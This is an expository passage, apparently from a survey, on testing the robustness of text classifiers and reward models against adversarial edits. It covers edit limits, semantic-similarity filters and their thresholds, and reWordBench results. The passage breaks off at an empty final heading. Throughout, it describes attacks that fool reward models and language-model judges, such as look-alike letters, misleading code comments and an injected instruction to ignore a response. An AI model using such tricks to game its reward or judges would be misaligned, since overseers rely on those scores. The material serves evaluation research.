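*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) sets a limit in advance, editing only a chosen percentage of the most important words. Its substitutes come from a language model that takes context into account. The paper compares the two attacks on the same classifiers, and multiplying each attack's share of changed words by the average text length gives a rough count of the words changed.

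| Texts | Average length | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 43 words | 22.0%, about 9 words | 15.4%, about 7 words |
| Film reviews | 215 words | 6.1%, about 13 words | 4.4%, about 9 words |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 words | 11.7%, about 104 words | 1.1%, about 10 words |

BERT-Attack needed to change between 7 and 10 words on average, although the longest texts were 20 times the length of the shortest. If reward models behave similarly, a percentage limit that is just enough for short responses would be far too loose for long ones. The low counts don't show that the edits were valid, and BERT-Attack acknowledges that its language model sometimes proposes antonyms or irrelevant words.

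Later researchers often reused these attacks along with their settings. Wu and colleagues adapted most of their typo and paraphrase edits for reward models from the TextAttack library. Lin and colleagues used the same library on their paper graders, limiting several attacks to the 50 most important words to save computing time. They did not base that limit on how much a paper can be edited before its quality changes.

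### When a count is the right limit

Counting edits works well when the question is about how many typing or scanning errors a text contains. Wu and colleagues use typos to imitate hurried typing, including hits on neighboring keys, and look-alike letters to imitate errors from scanned text. A tester who knows how often such errors occur can copy that rate. The rates in *reWordBench* are much higher than most people would leave in a message. It swaps letters in half of all words or puts another one-character typo in 30% of them. Typos are also more realistic in prompts, which people type, than in responses, which chatbots usually spell correctly.

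Certified robustness also requires counting edits, because it means a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every text within r edits of the original, including texts no attacker has tried. Such a proof needs an exactly defined set of texts, and "every text with the same meaning" is too vague to define one.

One common method, randomized smoothing, deletes random parts of the input many times and combines the classifier's answers to the shortened copies by vote. Two texts that differ in only a few places produce many identical copies, because the deletions often remove the differences. If the majority is large enough, a few edits therefore can't change the combined answer. This guarantee is probabilistic and covers the combined vote, not the original classifier. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids both limitations by computing a guarantee for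 the classifier itself in a single pass.

The unit used to count edits also matters for provable robustness guarantees. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies randomized smoothing to tokens. With the tokenizer from the "development" example, a guarantee for three token edits would not cover the single typo "develfopment", because that typo takes more than three token edits.

A guarantee over all small edits would force a reward model to give "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" nearly the same score. A better guarantee would cover a narrower set of edits, such as misspellings of long words, and exclude changes to digits and negations.

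## Filtering edits by similarity of meaning

Replacing a word with its antonym can take no more edits than replacing it with a synonym, so many attacks add a similarity filter. This is a second model that scores how close the original and edited texts are in meaning, and the attack discards edits that score below a threshold. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that when an edit passes the filter and changes the tested model's output, the mistake may be in either the filter or the tested model.

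### Comparing vectors

The simplest filters compare vectors, which here are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Training gives words that appear in similar contexts vectors that point in similar directions. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, which the filter treats as unrelated.

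TextFooler first uses the cosine similarity between word vectors to find near-synonyms for a single word, and drops any that score below a minimum. Ordinary word vectors are often similar for antonyms, because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler therefore uses vectors adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

Comparing single words still leaves out the sentence around them. In one example from Jin and colleagues, their attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in the sentence "One man shows the ransom money to the other". The two words are close in meaning in a sentence about evidence, but not in this one.

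TextFooler's next filter compares whole passages. It uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts a text of any length into a single vector of fixed size. The attack encodes the text before and after a swap and keeps the swap only if the two vectors are similar enough. In one film review, the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when it used this filter and with "mise" when it didn't. In another, it replaced "expressive" with "affective" instead of "diction", which is better but still not a synonym. The encoder dates from 2018 and is still used, for example in *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

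### Matching tokens with BERTScore

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model such as BERT reads each text and gives every token a vector that depends on its context, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". For each token in the original, the method finds the most similar token anywhere in the edited text, then averages these best matches. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write it as

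R = Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

where vᵢ is the vector of the i-th original token, v′ⱼ is that of the j-th edited token, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for rarer words.

This version only matches tokens from the original to the edited text, so it detects insertions poorly, including padding at the end of a response. If an edit adds "not" to a sentence, every original token still matches its copy in the edited text, and the score drops only because the new word slightly changes its neighbors' vectors. The full BERTScore also matches tokens from the edited text to the original, so an inserted word counts, but only as one token among many.

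Guo and colleagues use BERTScore as a penalty instead of a threshold. Their attack minimizes a sum that includes λ × (1 − R), where R is the BERTScore similarity and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A large enough gain against the classifier can therefore outweigh a loss of meaning. The attack doesn't guarantee a minimum similarity, so the tester would have to check for it afterwards.

High BERTScores can be misleading. Lin and colleagues attacked language models that grade scientific papers and measured BERTScore on the sentences each attack changed. The table shows each attack's average BERTScore next to its change to the same sample sentence.

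| Attack | Change in the sample sentence | Average BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | "model" becomes "paragon" | 0.9885 |
| BERT-Attack | "implicit" becomes "explicit" | 0.9828 |
| DeepWordBug | A typo in "conjunction" | 0.9816 |
| PuncAttack | "conjunction" becomes "c&onjunction" | 0.9749 |
| StyleAdv | Adds "a variety of" and "the", drops a hyphen | 0.8558 |

Scores above 0.98, which Lin and colleagues interpret as high semantic similarity, mostly show that few words changed. The sample sentence has 20 words, so if 19 match perfectly and the twentieth matches nothing, the average is still 0.95. Replacing a word with its opposite also scored slightly higher on average than putting a stray "&" inside a word, even though no reader would be misled by the "&".

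The same study also compared human reviews of scientific papers with one another. The average BERTScore was 0.8403 for two reviews of the same paper and 0.8468 for reviews of different papers, so texts of the same genre can evidently score about 0.84 without sharing any specific content. Some BERTScore software rescales scores to spread them out, so a threshold that suits one setup may be useless in another.

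### Entailment and language-model judges

An entailment classifier takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A two-way entailment filter accepts an edit only if the original and edited texts imply each other. Both directions are necessary. For example, "Sharks and dolphins live in the ocean" implies "Sharks live in the ocean", so a filter that checked only whether the original implies the edited text would accept the deletion of "and dolphins". The reverse check rejects this edit because the shorter sentence doesn't imply that dolphins live in the ocean.

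An entailment check comes closer than cosine similarity to what a tester wants to know. It should label a changed dose or a removed "not" as a contradiction, even if the edit changed only a few characters. But the standard training sets for entailment consist of short sentences, so a tester may have to split a long response and check it piece by piece. Entailment also doesn't cover tone, layout or spelling.

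Entailment classifiers are a common target of attacks. TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT-based one from 89.4% to 4.0%, and Chen and colleagues reduced the accuracy of similar classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries. Some of those edits will have changed the correct answer, so the true error rates are lower than these figures imply. Still, an attack that searches for edits that pass an entailment filter could find the filter's mistakes just as easily.

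A more flexible option is to give a language model both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing. The tester can include the user's prompt to show which details matter, and can tell the model to list every difference in numbers, negations, names and hedges before giving a verdict. The verdict depends on the instruction, because a model asked only whether two texts are "roughly the same" could reasonably accept a change from 5 mg to 6 mg.

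Small edits can also sway language-model judges. Lin and colleagues raised the total score by at least one point for 71% to 92% of papers in one dataset, depending on the attack and the model. Luck accounts for some of these successes, because the total covers eight aspects, the graders' output was partly random, and the attack kept its best attempt. Grading one text is also a different task from comparing two. Reward models carry a further risk because developers usually build them from language models. A judge and a reward model built from the same language model may overlook the same changes.

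### Thresholds in use

Published thresholds are hard to compare because they apply to different models and different spans of text. The table includes BAE, an attack that uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and a strict setup from *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021).

| Attack or test | What the filter compares | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code |
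| TextFooler | Sentence vectors, in a 15-word window around the swap | 0.5 (a cosine of about 0.88) |
| TextBugger | Sentence vectors | 0.8 |
| BAE | Sentence vectors, in a 15-word window | 0.8, or 0.1 for texts shorter than the window |
| *reWordBench* | Sentence vectors, for back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion only | 0.7 |
| *reWordBench* | Paraphrases | None |
| Berger and colleagues | Word vectors and BERTScore | 0.9 for each |

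The BAE figures are uncertain. They come from notes in the code of the attack library TextAttack, which quote the BAE paper and an email from one of its authors. Morris instead gives BAE's threshold as 0.5.

TextFooler's minimum similarity of 0.5 is stricter than a cosine similarity of 0.5. According to notes in TextAttack, the original code calculates similarity as 1 minus the angle between the two vectors in radians, without dividing the angle by π. The minimum therefore allows an angle of at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.88. A tester who sets the minimum to 0.5 in software that computes an ordinary cosine would allow angles of up to 60 degrees.

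Two other settings in TextAttack's version of TextFooler loosen the filter. The first skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words, which would exempt many chatbot answers, including "Dolphin and shark." The second compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up. For example, three swaps in the same window that each turn the vector by 0.5 radians in the same direction would turn it by 1.5 radians in total. Each swap would pass, but the cosine with the original would be 0.07. Real swaps rarely all turn the vector in the same direction, but only a final comparison with the original can rule this out.

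A filter can also be so strict that it leaves no edits to test. Berger and colleagues counted the words within a cosine of 0.9 of each word in a vocabulary of 65,713. Words had 0.72 such neighbors on average, and those with at least one had an average of 2.63, so about 73% of words had no permitted replacement. With these filters, a greedy search fooled a film-review classifier on 20.6% of texts, compared with 100% without them. Picking permitted replacements at random still succeeded on 11.5%. Other researchers used human raters to tune thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, which also lowered success rates sharply.

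Reporting how many candidate edits to each response passed the filter would help readers of a reward-model test tell whether the model is robust or the filter is too strict.

### Why long responses weaken a threshold

A similarity score for a whole text becomes less sensitive to each word as the text gets longer. A toy model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that every word has a vector of length 1, that the vectors of different words are all at right angles, and that a text's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. Now replace k of the n words with unrelated ones. The n − k unchanged words each contribute 1 to the product of the two text vectors, and the replaced words contribute nothing. Each text vector has length √n, so

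cosine = (n − k) / (√n × √n) = (n − k) / n.

A threshold t therefore allows n × (1 − t) replaced words, rounded down.

| Length of response | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 words | 60 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 400 words | 120 | 80 | 40 | 8 |

In this model, a similarity threshold only limits the percentage of words changed. In a 200-word text, even a strict threshold of 0.98 allows four changes, enough to alter a dose, a date, a name and a "not". The threshold would have to be above 0.995 to exclude a single replaced word, and that would also exclude nearly every genuine paraphrase.

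Real encoders account for word order and context, and replacements are usually near-synonyms. The toy model can represent near-synonyms by giving each new word a cosine of c with the word it replaces, which makes the text's cosine 1 − (k/n)(1 − c). With c = 0.7, the text's cosine never falls below 0.7, even when every word changes.

The averages Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler's attacks on BERT allow a rough comparison. They describe the similarity as a cosine, but their code may have used the same 1-minus-angle formula as for the threshold. The last column converts the values on that assumption.

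| Texts | Average length | Words changed | Toy model, unrelated words | Toy model, near-synonyms (c = 0.7) | Reported similarity | Converted to cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 16.7% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| News items | 43 words | 22.0% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Business reviews | 152 words | 13.9% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 6.1% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
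| Real and fake news articles | 885 words | 11.7% | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The near-synonym version comes within about 0.03 of every measured value if the conversion is right. Otherwise, real encoders are more sensitive than either version of the toy model. Either way, texts with a smaller share of changed words score higher. Across all their text-classification experiments, Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in average similarity. They took this as a sign that both measures work. It also suggests that the encoder added little to counting changed words, at least for edits that had already passed the attack's filters.

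Comparing only a window of text around each edit stops the similarity score from depending on the response's length. In the toy model, replacing one word in a 15-word window gives a cosine of 14/15, or 0.93, whether the full response has 20 words or 2,000. That still passes TextFooler's effective threshold of 0.88, so a window is useful only with a stricter threshold and a comparison against the original text.

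If an edit deletes k of an answer's n words instead of replacing them, the shorter text's vector has length √(n − k), so the cosine is √((n − k)/n). Deleting one word from "Dolphin and shark." gives √(2/3), or 0.82, and deleting one from a two-word answer gives 0.71. In the toy model, the 0.7 threshold in *reWordBench* would therefore allow the deletion of any one word from any answer of two or more words, including the deletions that leave only one animal. The real encoder may be stricter, but a threshold of 0.7 does not distinguish the words that make an answer correct from the rest.

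### Edits that fool the filter

Morris calls an edit that passes the filter despite changing the meaning a second-order adversarial example. In one example, from an attack on an entailment classifier, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side" and the hypothesis is "Two men are sitting down", which the classifier correctly labels as entailed. The attack changes the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly switches its label to contradiction with 99.9% confidence. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two versions of the hypothesis a cosine similarity of 0.93, well above most thresholds in use, so an ordinary attack would have recorded the classifier's correct answer as an error.

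Morris attacked filters to find out how often they fail like this. The attack replaces words with antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, using the language model GPT-2 to screen out antonyms that are too unlikely in context. It succeeds if at least three words change and the similarity stays above the threshold. A matching attack on ordinary classifiers uses WordNet synonyms instead.

Running both attacks at many thresholds produces what Morris calls a constraint robustness curve. It plots the synonym attack's success rate against the classifier on the vertical axis and the antonym attack's success rate against the filter on the horizontal axis. Both rates rise as the threshold falls. A good filter lets through many synonym edits before it lets through many antonym edits, so its curve rises steeply while the antonym rate is still low. The summary score is the area under the curve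 divided by the product of the two highest rates. In Morris's example, an area of 0.105 with highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A filter that begins to accept every antonym edit at the same threshold scores 0.

Morris used 100 texts from each of three datasets, with three classifiers per dataset. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher than BERTScore in all nine settings, though the two nearly tied in one. Each cell gives the encoder's score first.

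| Dataset | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.730 / 0.590 | 0.678 / 0.569 | 0.721 / 0.575 |
| Film-review phrases | 0.423 / 0.290 | 0.464 / 0.407 | 0.511 / 0.405 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.383 / 0.382 | 0.427 / 0.388 | 0.466 / 0.448 |

BERTScore did better than the encoder on another test, PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words. Some pairs are paraphrases and others differ in meaning. Morris measured how often each filter scored a random paraphrase above a random non-paraphrase, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.662 and the encoder 0.608. BERTScore also led by 0.710 to 0.635 on a set of sentences with synonym and antonym swaps. The encoder led by 0.827 to 0.764 on ordinary question pairs from Quora.

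Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words, and the encoder at detecting larger ones. Since the antonym attack had to change at least three words, it favored the encoder. The most harmful edits to a chatbot response often change a single digit or remove a "not", so Morris's nine-to-nil result is a poor reason to choose the encoder for a reward-model test. On PAWS, both filters were closer to guessing than to perfect separation.

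Morris also found that synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given point on the curves, and concluded that most reported adversarial examples may be real classifier errors. That inference is weak, because comparing the success rates of two separate attacks doesn't show how many of the synonym attack's successes were valid. The antonym attack had to make at least three reversals, while a synonym attack can change the meaning by accident with one poor synonym.

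The share of invalid successes also rises as the tested reward model gets better. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 edits, 10 of which changed the meaning. The reward model correctly changes its score for 8 of those 10 and incorrectly changes it for 2 of the other 990. The attack then reports 10 successes, 8 of which are the filter's mistakes, even though the filter was right about 99% of the edits it passed.

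Morris notes that an edit-distance limit cannot fail in this way, because the distance is an exact calculation with no second model to fool.

A tester can adapt Morris's procedure to any filter, including a recent embedding model or a language-model judge. The tester takes real responses and makes two versions of each, one a paraphrase that people have approved and the other with a single harmful change, such as a new digit, a missing negation or a swapped name. The tester then measures the share of harmful versions that the filter accepts and the share of approved paraphrases that it rejects. These results should be reported separately by response length, because a filter that catches a wrong digit in a 10-word answer may miss it in a 400-word one.

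### Paraphrasing without an edit limit

Paraphrase tests often have neither an edit limit nor a similarity threshold. In *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to paraphrase each prompt and response while keeping the style and leaving the meaning completely unchanged. This instruction was the only constraint, and they acknowledge that it doesn't strictly guarantee equivalence, although the results looked reasonable in a small manual check. They did not paraphrase mathematics or code.

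Their example about ocean animals shows how uneven the result can be. The chosen answer only swaps its two animals and keeps its three words. The rejected answer, "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins.", grows from 8 words to 14:

> The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins.

The paraphrase drops the claim that these animals are common and adds padding. If a reward model that favors longer text now preferred the rejected answer, the cause could be the extra length rather than the new wording.

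A paraphraser may also change the layout, such as by turning a list into a paragraph, without altering any facts. Hedges are easy to lose because they carry little of a sentence's content. "This may reduce the pain" and "This reduces the pain" look like natural paraphrases of each other, but the second makes a stronger claim, and a reward model should score them differently if the evidence is weak.

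A paraphraser also tends to move text towards its own style. Many wordings can preserve a text's meaning, and a language model favours those that its training has made probable. A terse human answer may therefore come back as polished chatbot prose, while an answer that the same model wrote may hardly change. When the two responses in a preference pair come from different writers, the same instruction can lead to very different amounts of editing.

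This also makes it harder to evaluate reward models trained on paraphrases. Wu and colleagues used the same paraphraser and instruction to produce both their training data and their paraphrase test. Any improvement on that test could come partly from training on Llama's style, although the training also helped with quite different kinds of edit.

Back-translation makes a paraphrase by translating a text into another language and back. Wu and colleagues translated from English to Spanish and back five times, for a total of ten translations. If each one had a 98% chance of preserving everything important, all ten would do so only 82% of the time. Some losses come from differences between the languages. The Spanish word "su" can mean "his", "her", "its", "their" or "your", so "her dose" can return as "his dose" if the context doesn't show whose dose it is.

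Back-transcription converts a text to speech and then back to text. In the example from *reWordBench*, "Dolphin and shark." becomes "Dolphin in Shark." and "sharks" in the rejected answer becomes "sharps". These changes realistically imitate errors in voice input, but the result is not a paraphrase. A response with bullet points or bold type would also lose its formatting, because speech has neither.

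For both methods and for word deletion, Wu and colleagues tried up to ten times to produce an edit that passed the 0.7 threshold, and excluded the text if none did. Exclusions were rare, but a stricter test could exclude the responses that are hardest to reword, which may be the ones where exact wording matters most.

A tester can easily measure some of these problems by comparing the length and the number of list items and hedging words before and after paraphrasing, and can discard pairs in which one response changed much more than the other. To separate the effect of new wording from that of the paraphraser's style, the tester can paraphrase each response twice and compare the two paraphrases, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites. A large difference between the two paraphrases' scores is then stronger evidence of brittleness, provided both kept the original meaning.

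## Applying the same fixed edits to both responses

The simplest edit test needs only a reward model's scores and a list of preference pairs. The tester first measures the model's ranking accuracy, which is the fraction of pairs where it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The tester then edits both responses, and often the prompt, by a fixed rule, scores everything again, and subtracts the new accuracy from the old. The rule doesn't depend on the scores, so the result measures the effect of a typical edit of that kind rather than the most damaging one.

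The drop in accuracy is a net figure. If an edit turns 10% of the rankings from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although 18% of the rankings changed. A careful tester reports both percentages as well as the net drop.

### How reWordBench works

Wu and colleagues built *reWordBench* by applying 28 edits to RewardBench, a standard test set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Nine edits use templates, such as adding a random Twitter handle or encoding the prompt in a letter-shift cipher. Ten imitate natural noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The other nine target Python code, mathematics or harmful requests.

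Some of the 28 edits do not apply the same change to both responses. The ciphers and the "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to stop a chatbot from refusing, change only the prompt. Three edits to code and mathematics treat the chosen and rejected responses differently by design.

The researchers tested ten models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven score each response, and the other three are language models that read both responses and pick one. Only back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion had to pass the 0.7 similarity filter.

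### One model under ten edits

The table covers one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. The starting accuracy varies because each edit applies to a different subset of the pairs, and some drops differ by a point from the difference between the rounded accuracies.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "# bad" after every line of code in both responses | 93% | 93% | 0 |
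| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% | 1 |
| One word deleted | 91% | 89% | 2 |
| A random letter substituted in 30% of words | 91% | 85% | 5 |
| Back-transcription | 91% | 77% | 14 |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% | 16 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% | 23 |
| Look-alike letters | 90% | 59% | 32 |
| "# bad" on the chosen code, "# good" on the rejected code | 93% | 22% | 71 |
| Each response's code followed by the other's | 93% | 15% | 78 |

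Neither the number of edits nor their visibility predicts the size of the drop. Misspelling nearly a third of the words lowers the score by 5 points, while swapping in letters that look the same to a reader lowers it by 32. The two comment edits add almost the same number of characters, but one causes no drop and the other a drop of 71 points. Their effect depends on whether the added words favor one response over the other.

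Accuracy falling towards 50% is a different failure from accuracy falling below it. With look-alike letters, the model performs as if it were choosing at random on about three quarters of the pairs and ranking the rest as well as before. We would expect this if the unusual characters made the text hard for the model to process. But random choice alone would not lower accuracy to 22% or 15%. On those pairs, the edit systematically makes the model favor the worse response.

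Models also differ in which edits lower their accuracy most. One template edit, which places the chosen response above the prompt with an instruction to ignore that response, lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 82% and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's from 87% to 44%. The scoring model with the highest accuracy on unedited pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Typos made one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, more accurate. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 79% with random letter substitutions and to 81% with neighboring-key substitutions. Adding "# bad" to every line of both code responses raised it from 70% to 91%. These edits don't indicate which response is better, so the gains suggest that something unrelated to quality was lowering the model's accuracy on the original pairs. Its starting accuracy was low for a leaderboard model, possibly because the test's input format didn't suit the model.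 Reporting only average drops in accuracy would make these gains look like robustness.

### Which drops are the model's fault

A drop counts as brittleness in the reward model only if the chosen response is still better after the edit. Swapping in look-alike letters meets this condition because a reader sees no difference, so the whole 32-point drop counts. It matters in practice only where such letters are likely to appear.

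The misleading code comments don't harm both responses equally, but they still make a fair test because comments don't affect what a program does, and working code labeled "bad" is more useful than broken code labeled "good". The appended code doesn't affect the program either, since the original code in these pairs ends with a return statement and Python never reaches what follows. Both edits make the responses uglier, but this matters less than the difference between working and broken code.

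A similar edit to factual answers is harder to defend. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a fair edit as one after which people would still prefer the same response. In one of its edits, the better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a sentence calling it helpful and safe. Its example asks when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, with August 2 and July 4, 1776 as the answers. A programmer can ignore a comment and run the code, but someone who doesn't know the date has little else to go on and might sensibly distrust the answer with the warning. Researchers therefore need to measure whether people still prefer the same response after the edit.

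In RewardBench's mathematics test, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a model can tell them apart by layout alone. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, which suggests that part of its original accuracy came from recognizing the layout. InternLM2-20B, another of the ten models, went from 94% to 95%, so the swapped solutions could still be ranked correctly.

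Some of the benchmark's examples are not fair tests. Back-transcription turned "Dolphin and shark." into "Dolphin in Shark.", while the rejected response still named whales and dolphins. Most people would now pick the rejected response, but a reward model that did the same would be marked wrong. Word deletion produced "Dolphin shark.", which could be read as a list with missing punctuation or as a single, nonexistent species. The similarity filter evidently accepted both edits.

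Word deletion lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by only 2 points, so invalid deletions can't have inflated the measured drop much. Most responses are far longer than three words and can lose one without changing meaning. Back-transcription lowered accuracy by 14 points, so damage to the text could have inflated that drop much more.

One cipher edit shifts each letter of the prompt by 13 places and another by 2, and both include an explanation of the cipher for the model. In the printed example of the 2-place version, the explanation gives the shift as 13 places, which contradicts the encoded text below it. If the researchers used that wording in the test, the faulty instruction could account for some of the Skywork model's fall from 91% to 60%.

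Paraphrases are the hardest edits to judge because nobody knows how many changed the correct ranking, but comparing models gives a rough idea. If paraphrasing had reversed the correct ranking in 16% of pairs, any model that judged the new texts well would have lost about 16 points. InternLM2-20B lost 8 on the same paraphrases. Unless InternLM2-20B missed real changes in the correct ranking, invalid pairs can account for at most about half of the Skywork model's 16-point drop, and the rest is brittleness. The same comparison works for any fixed set of edits and needs no extra testing once several models have been scored.

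### Training a reward model on paraphrases

The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained with a paraphrase penalty learned from a dataset of rated responses. Training minimized the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

where r is the model's score, y the response, y′ its paraphrase, s the rating and α a weight, which they set to 10. The first term penalizes a wrong score, and the second is the paraphrase penalty. With this weight, a gap of 0.5 between a response and its paraphrase costs 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, as much as missing the rating by about 1.6.

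The table compares this model's results on the four parts of RewardBench with those of a model trained without the second term. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first and the paraphrase-trained model's second.

| Part | Accuracy on unedited pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 15.3 / 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% | 16.6 / 8.7 |
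| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% | 9.2 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 20.7 / 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between the responses, the drop almost halved. However, more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on unedited pairs, while accuracy on edited pairs rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model had a smaller drop but was less accurate on both edited and unedited pairs. The drop means little without both accuracies, because a model that ranked every pair at random would have no drop.

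The training carried over to edits the model had never seen. On Chat Hard, the average drop from edits other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. A third model, which had simply treated the paraphrases as extra training examples, lost 6.8 points. One explanation for such similar losses across three differently trained models is that the paraphrases blurred the subtle differences that made one response better, so no training could recover the original ranking.

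On Safety, by contrast, paraphrasing caused a drop of 11.8 points for the ordinary model and 3.9 for the paraphrase-trained model. Most of the ordinary model's drop was probably real brittleness, because the paraphrase-trained model could still rank the same texts.

The paraphrase-trained model was also somewhat better at choosing responses. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to compare the selections. The paraphrase-trained model's selections won up to 59% of the time. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so a stylistic bias shared by the two models could explain part of the advantage. Length probably does not, since the model's selections still won 57% and 58% of comparisons on two sets of prompts when the responses differed in length by at most three tokens.

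In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) improved accuracy on edited pairs without lowering it on unedited ones. Their training data includes responses in which a language model has improved or worsened a single quality, such as factual accuracy. It also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, which the reward model is trained to score equally. *reWordBench* was not public, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators and reported results for 23 edits.

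In one set of runs, their method raised average accuracy on edited pairs from 60.0% with ordinary training to 67.9%, and on RewardBench from 80.6% to 85.2%. The gap between the two averages narrowed by only 3.3 points, from 20.6 to 17.3, which is less than half the gain on edited pairs. Judging by the gap alone would understate that gain, and it would also overrate the paraphrase-trained model on Safety.

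Srivastava and colleagues also tried training on paraphrases labeled as ties. They warn that a rewrite can accidentally change the content that determines quality, and the reward model then learns to ignore a difference that should affect its score.

### Testing confidence as well as rankings

*Reward Auditor* measures a reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. Zang and colleagues record this probability for each pair before and after an edit and take the difference. Here is an invented example with five pairs.

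| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Ranking accuracy is 100% before and after the edits because every confidence stays above 0.5. But confidence fell in four out of five pairs, by 0.066 on average. We still need to check whether chance could explain such a drop.

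*Reward Auditor* answers it with a paired permutation test. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five pairs give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. Only two of them produce an average fall of at least 0.066, the observed one and the one in which pair 4 also falls. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, which is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

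With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the test draws B of them at random and counts the number c that are at least as extreme as the real result. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1), where adding 1 keeps it above zero. Unlike the t-test, this method doesn't assume that the falls follow a bell curve. Zang and colleagues checked that assumption and found that it failed for nearly every model under several edits.

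Statistical significance says nothing about size, since a large enough sample makes even a trivial fall significant. The audit therefore also computes an effect size,

e = average fall / standard deviation of the falls,

and flags a model only if the p-value is below the cutoff and e is above a margin that the tester chooses. In the example, e is 0.066 / 0.063, or about 1.04.

Choosing the margin is hard because e depends on how consistent the falls in confidence are, as well as on their size. Suppose one edit lowers confidence by 0.9 percentage points on half of the pairs and by 1.1 on the other half. The average fall is 1 point, the standard deviation is 0.1 and e is 10. Suppose a second edit lowers confidence by 80 points on one pair in ten and doesn't change the rest. The average fall is 8 points, the standard deviation is 24 and e is only 0.33, although this edit does far more harm.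 Reporting the average fall next to e would keep readers from mistaking a small, consistent effect for a large one.

Confidence also barely changes when the two scores are far apart. If the chosen response's lead shrinks from 20 points to 10, confidence falls by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The last step corrects for the number of tests. Ten edits on 26 models make 260 tests, and with a cutoff of 0.05, about 13 of them would look significant even if no edit had any effect. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / L, and flags the first k results. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. With ten tests, a single result is flagged on its own only if its p-value is 0.005 or less, but four results with p-values of 0.02 or less are all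 flagged. Zang and colleagues adapt the procedure so that groups of edits with many apparent effects get looser cutoffs.

### What the audit found

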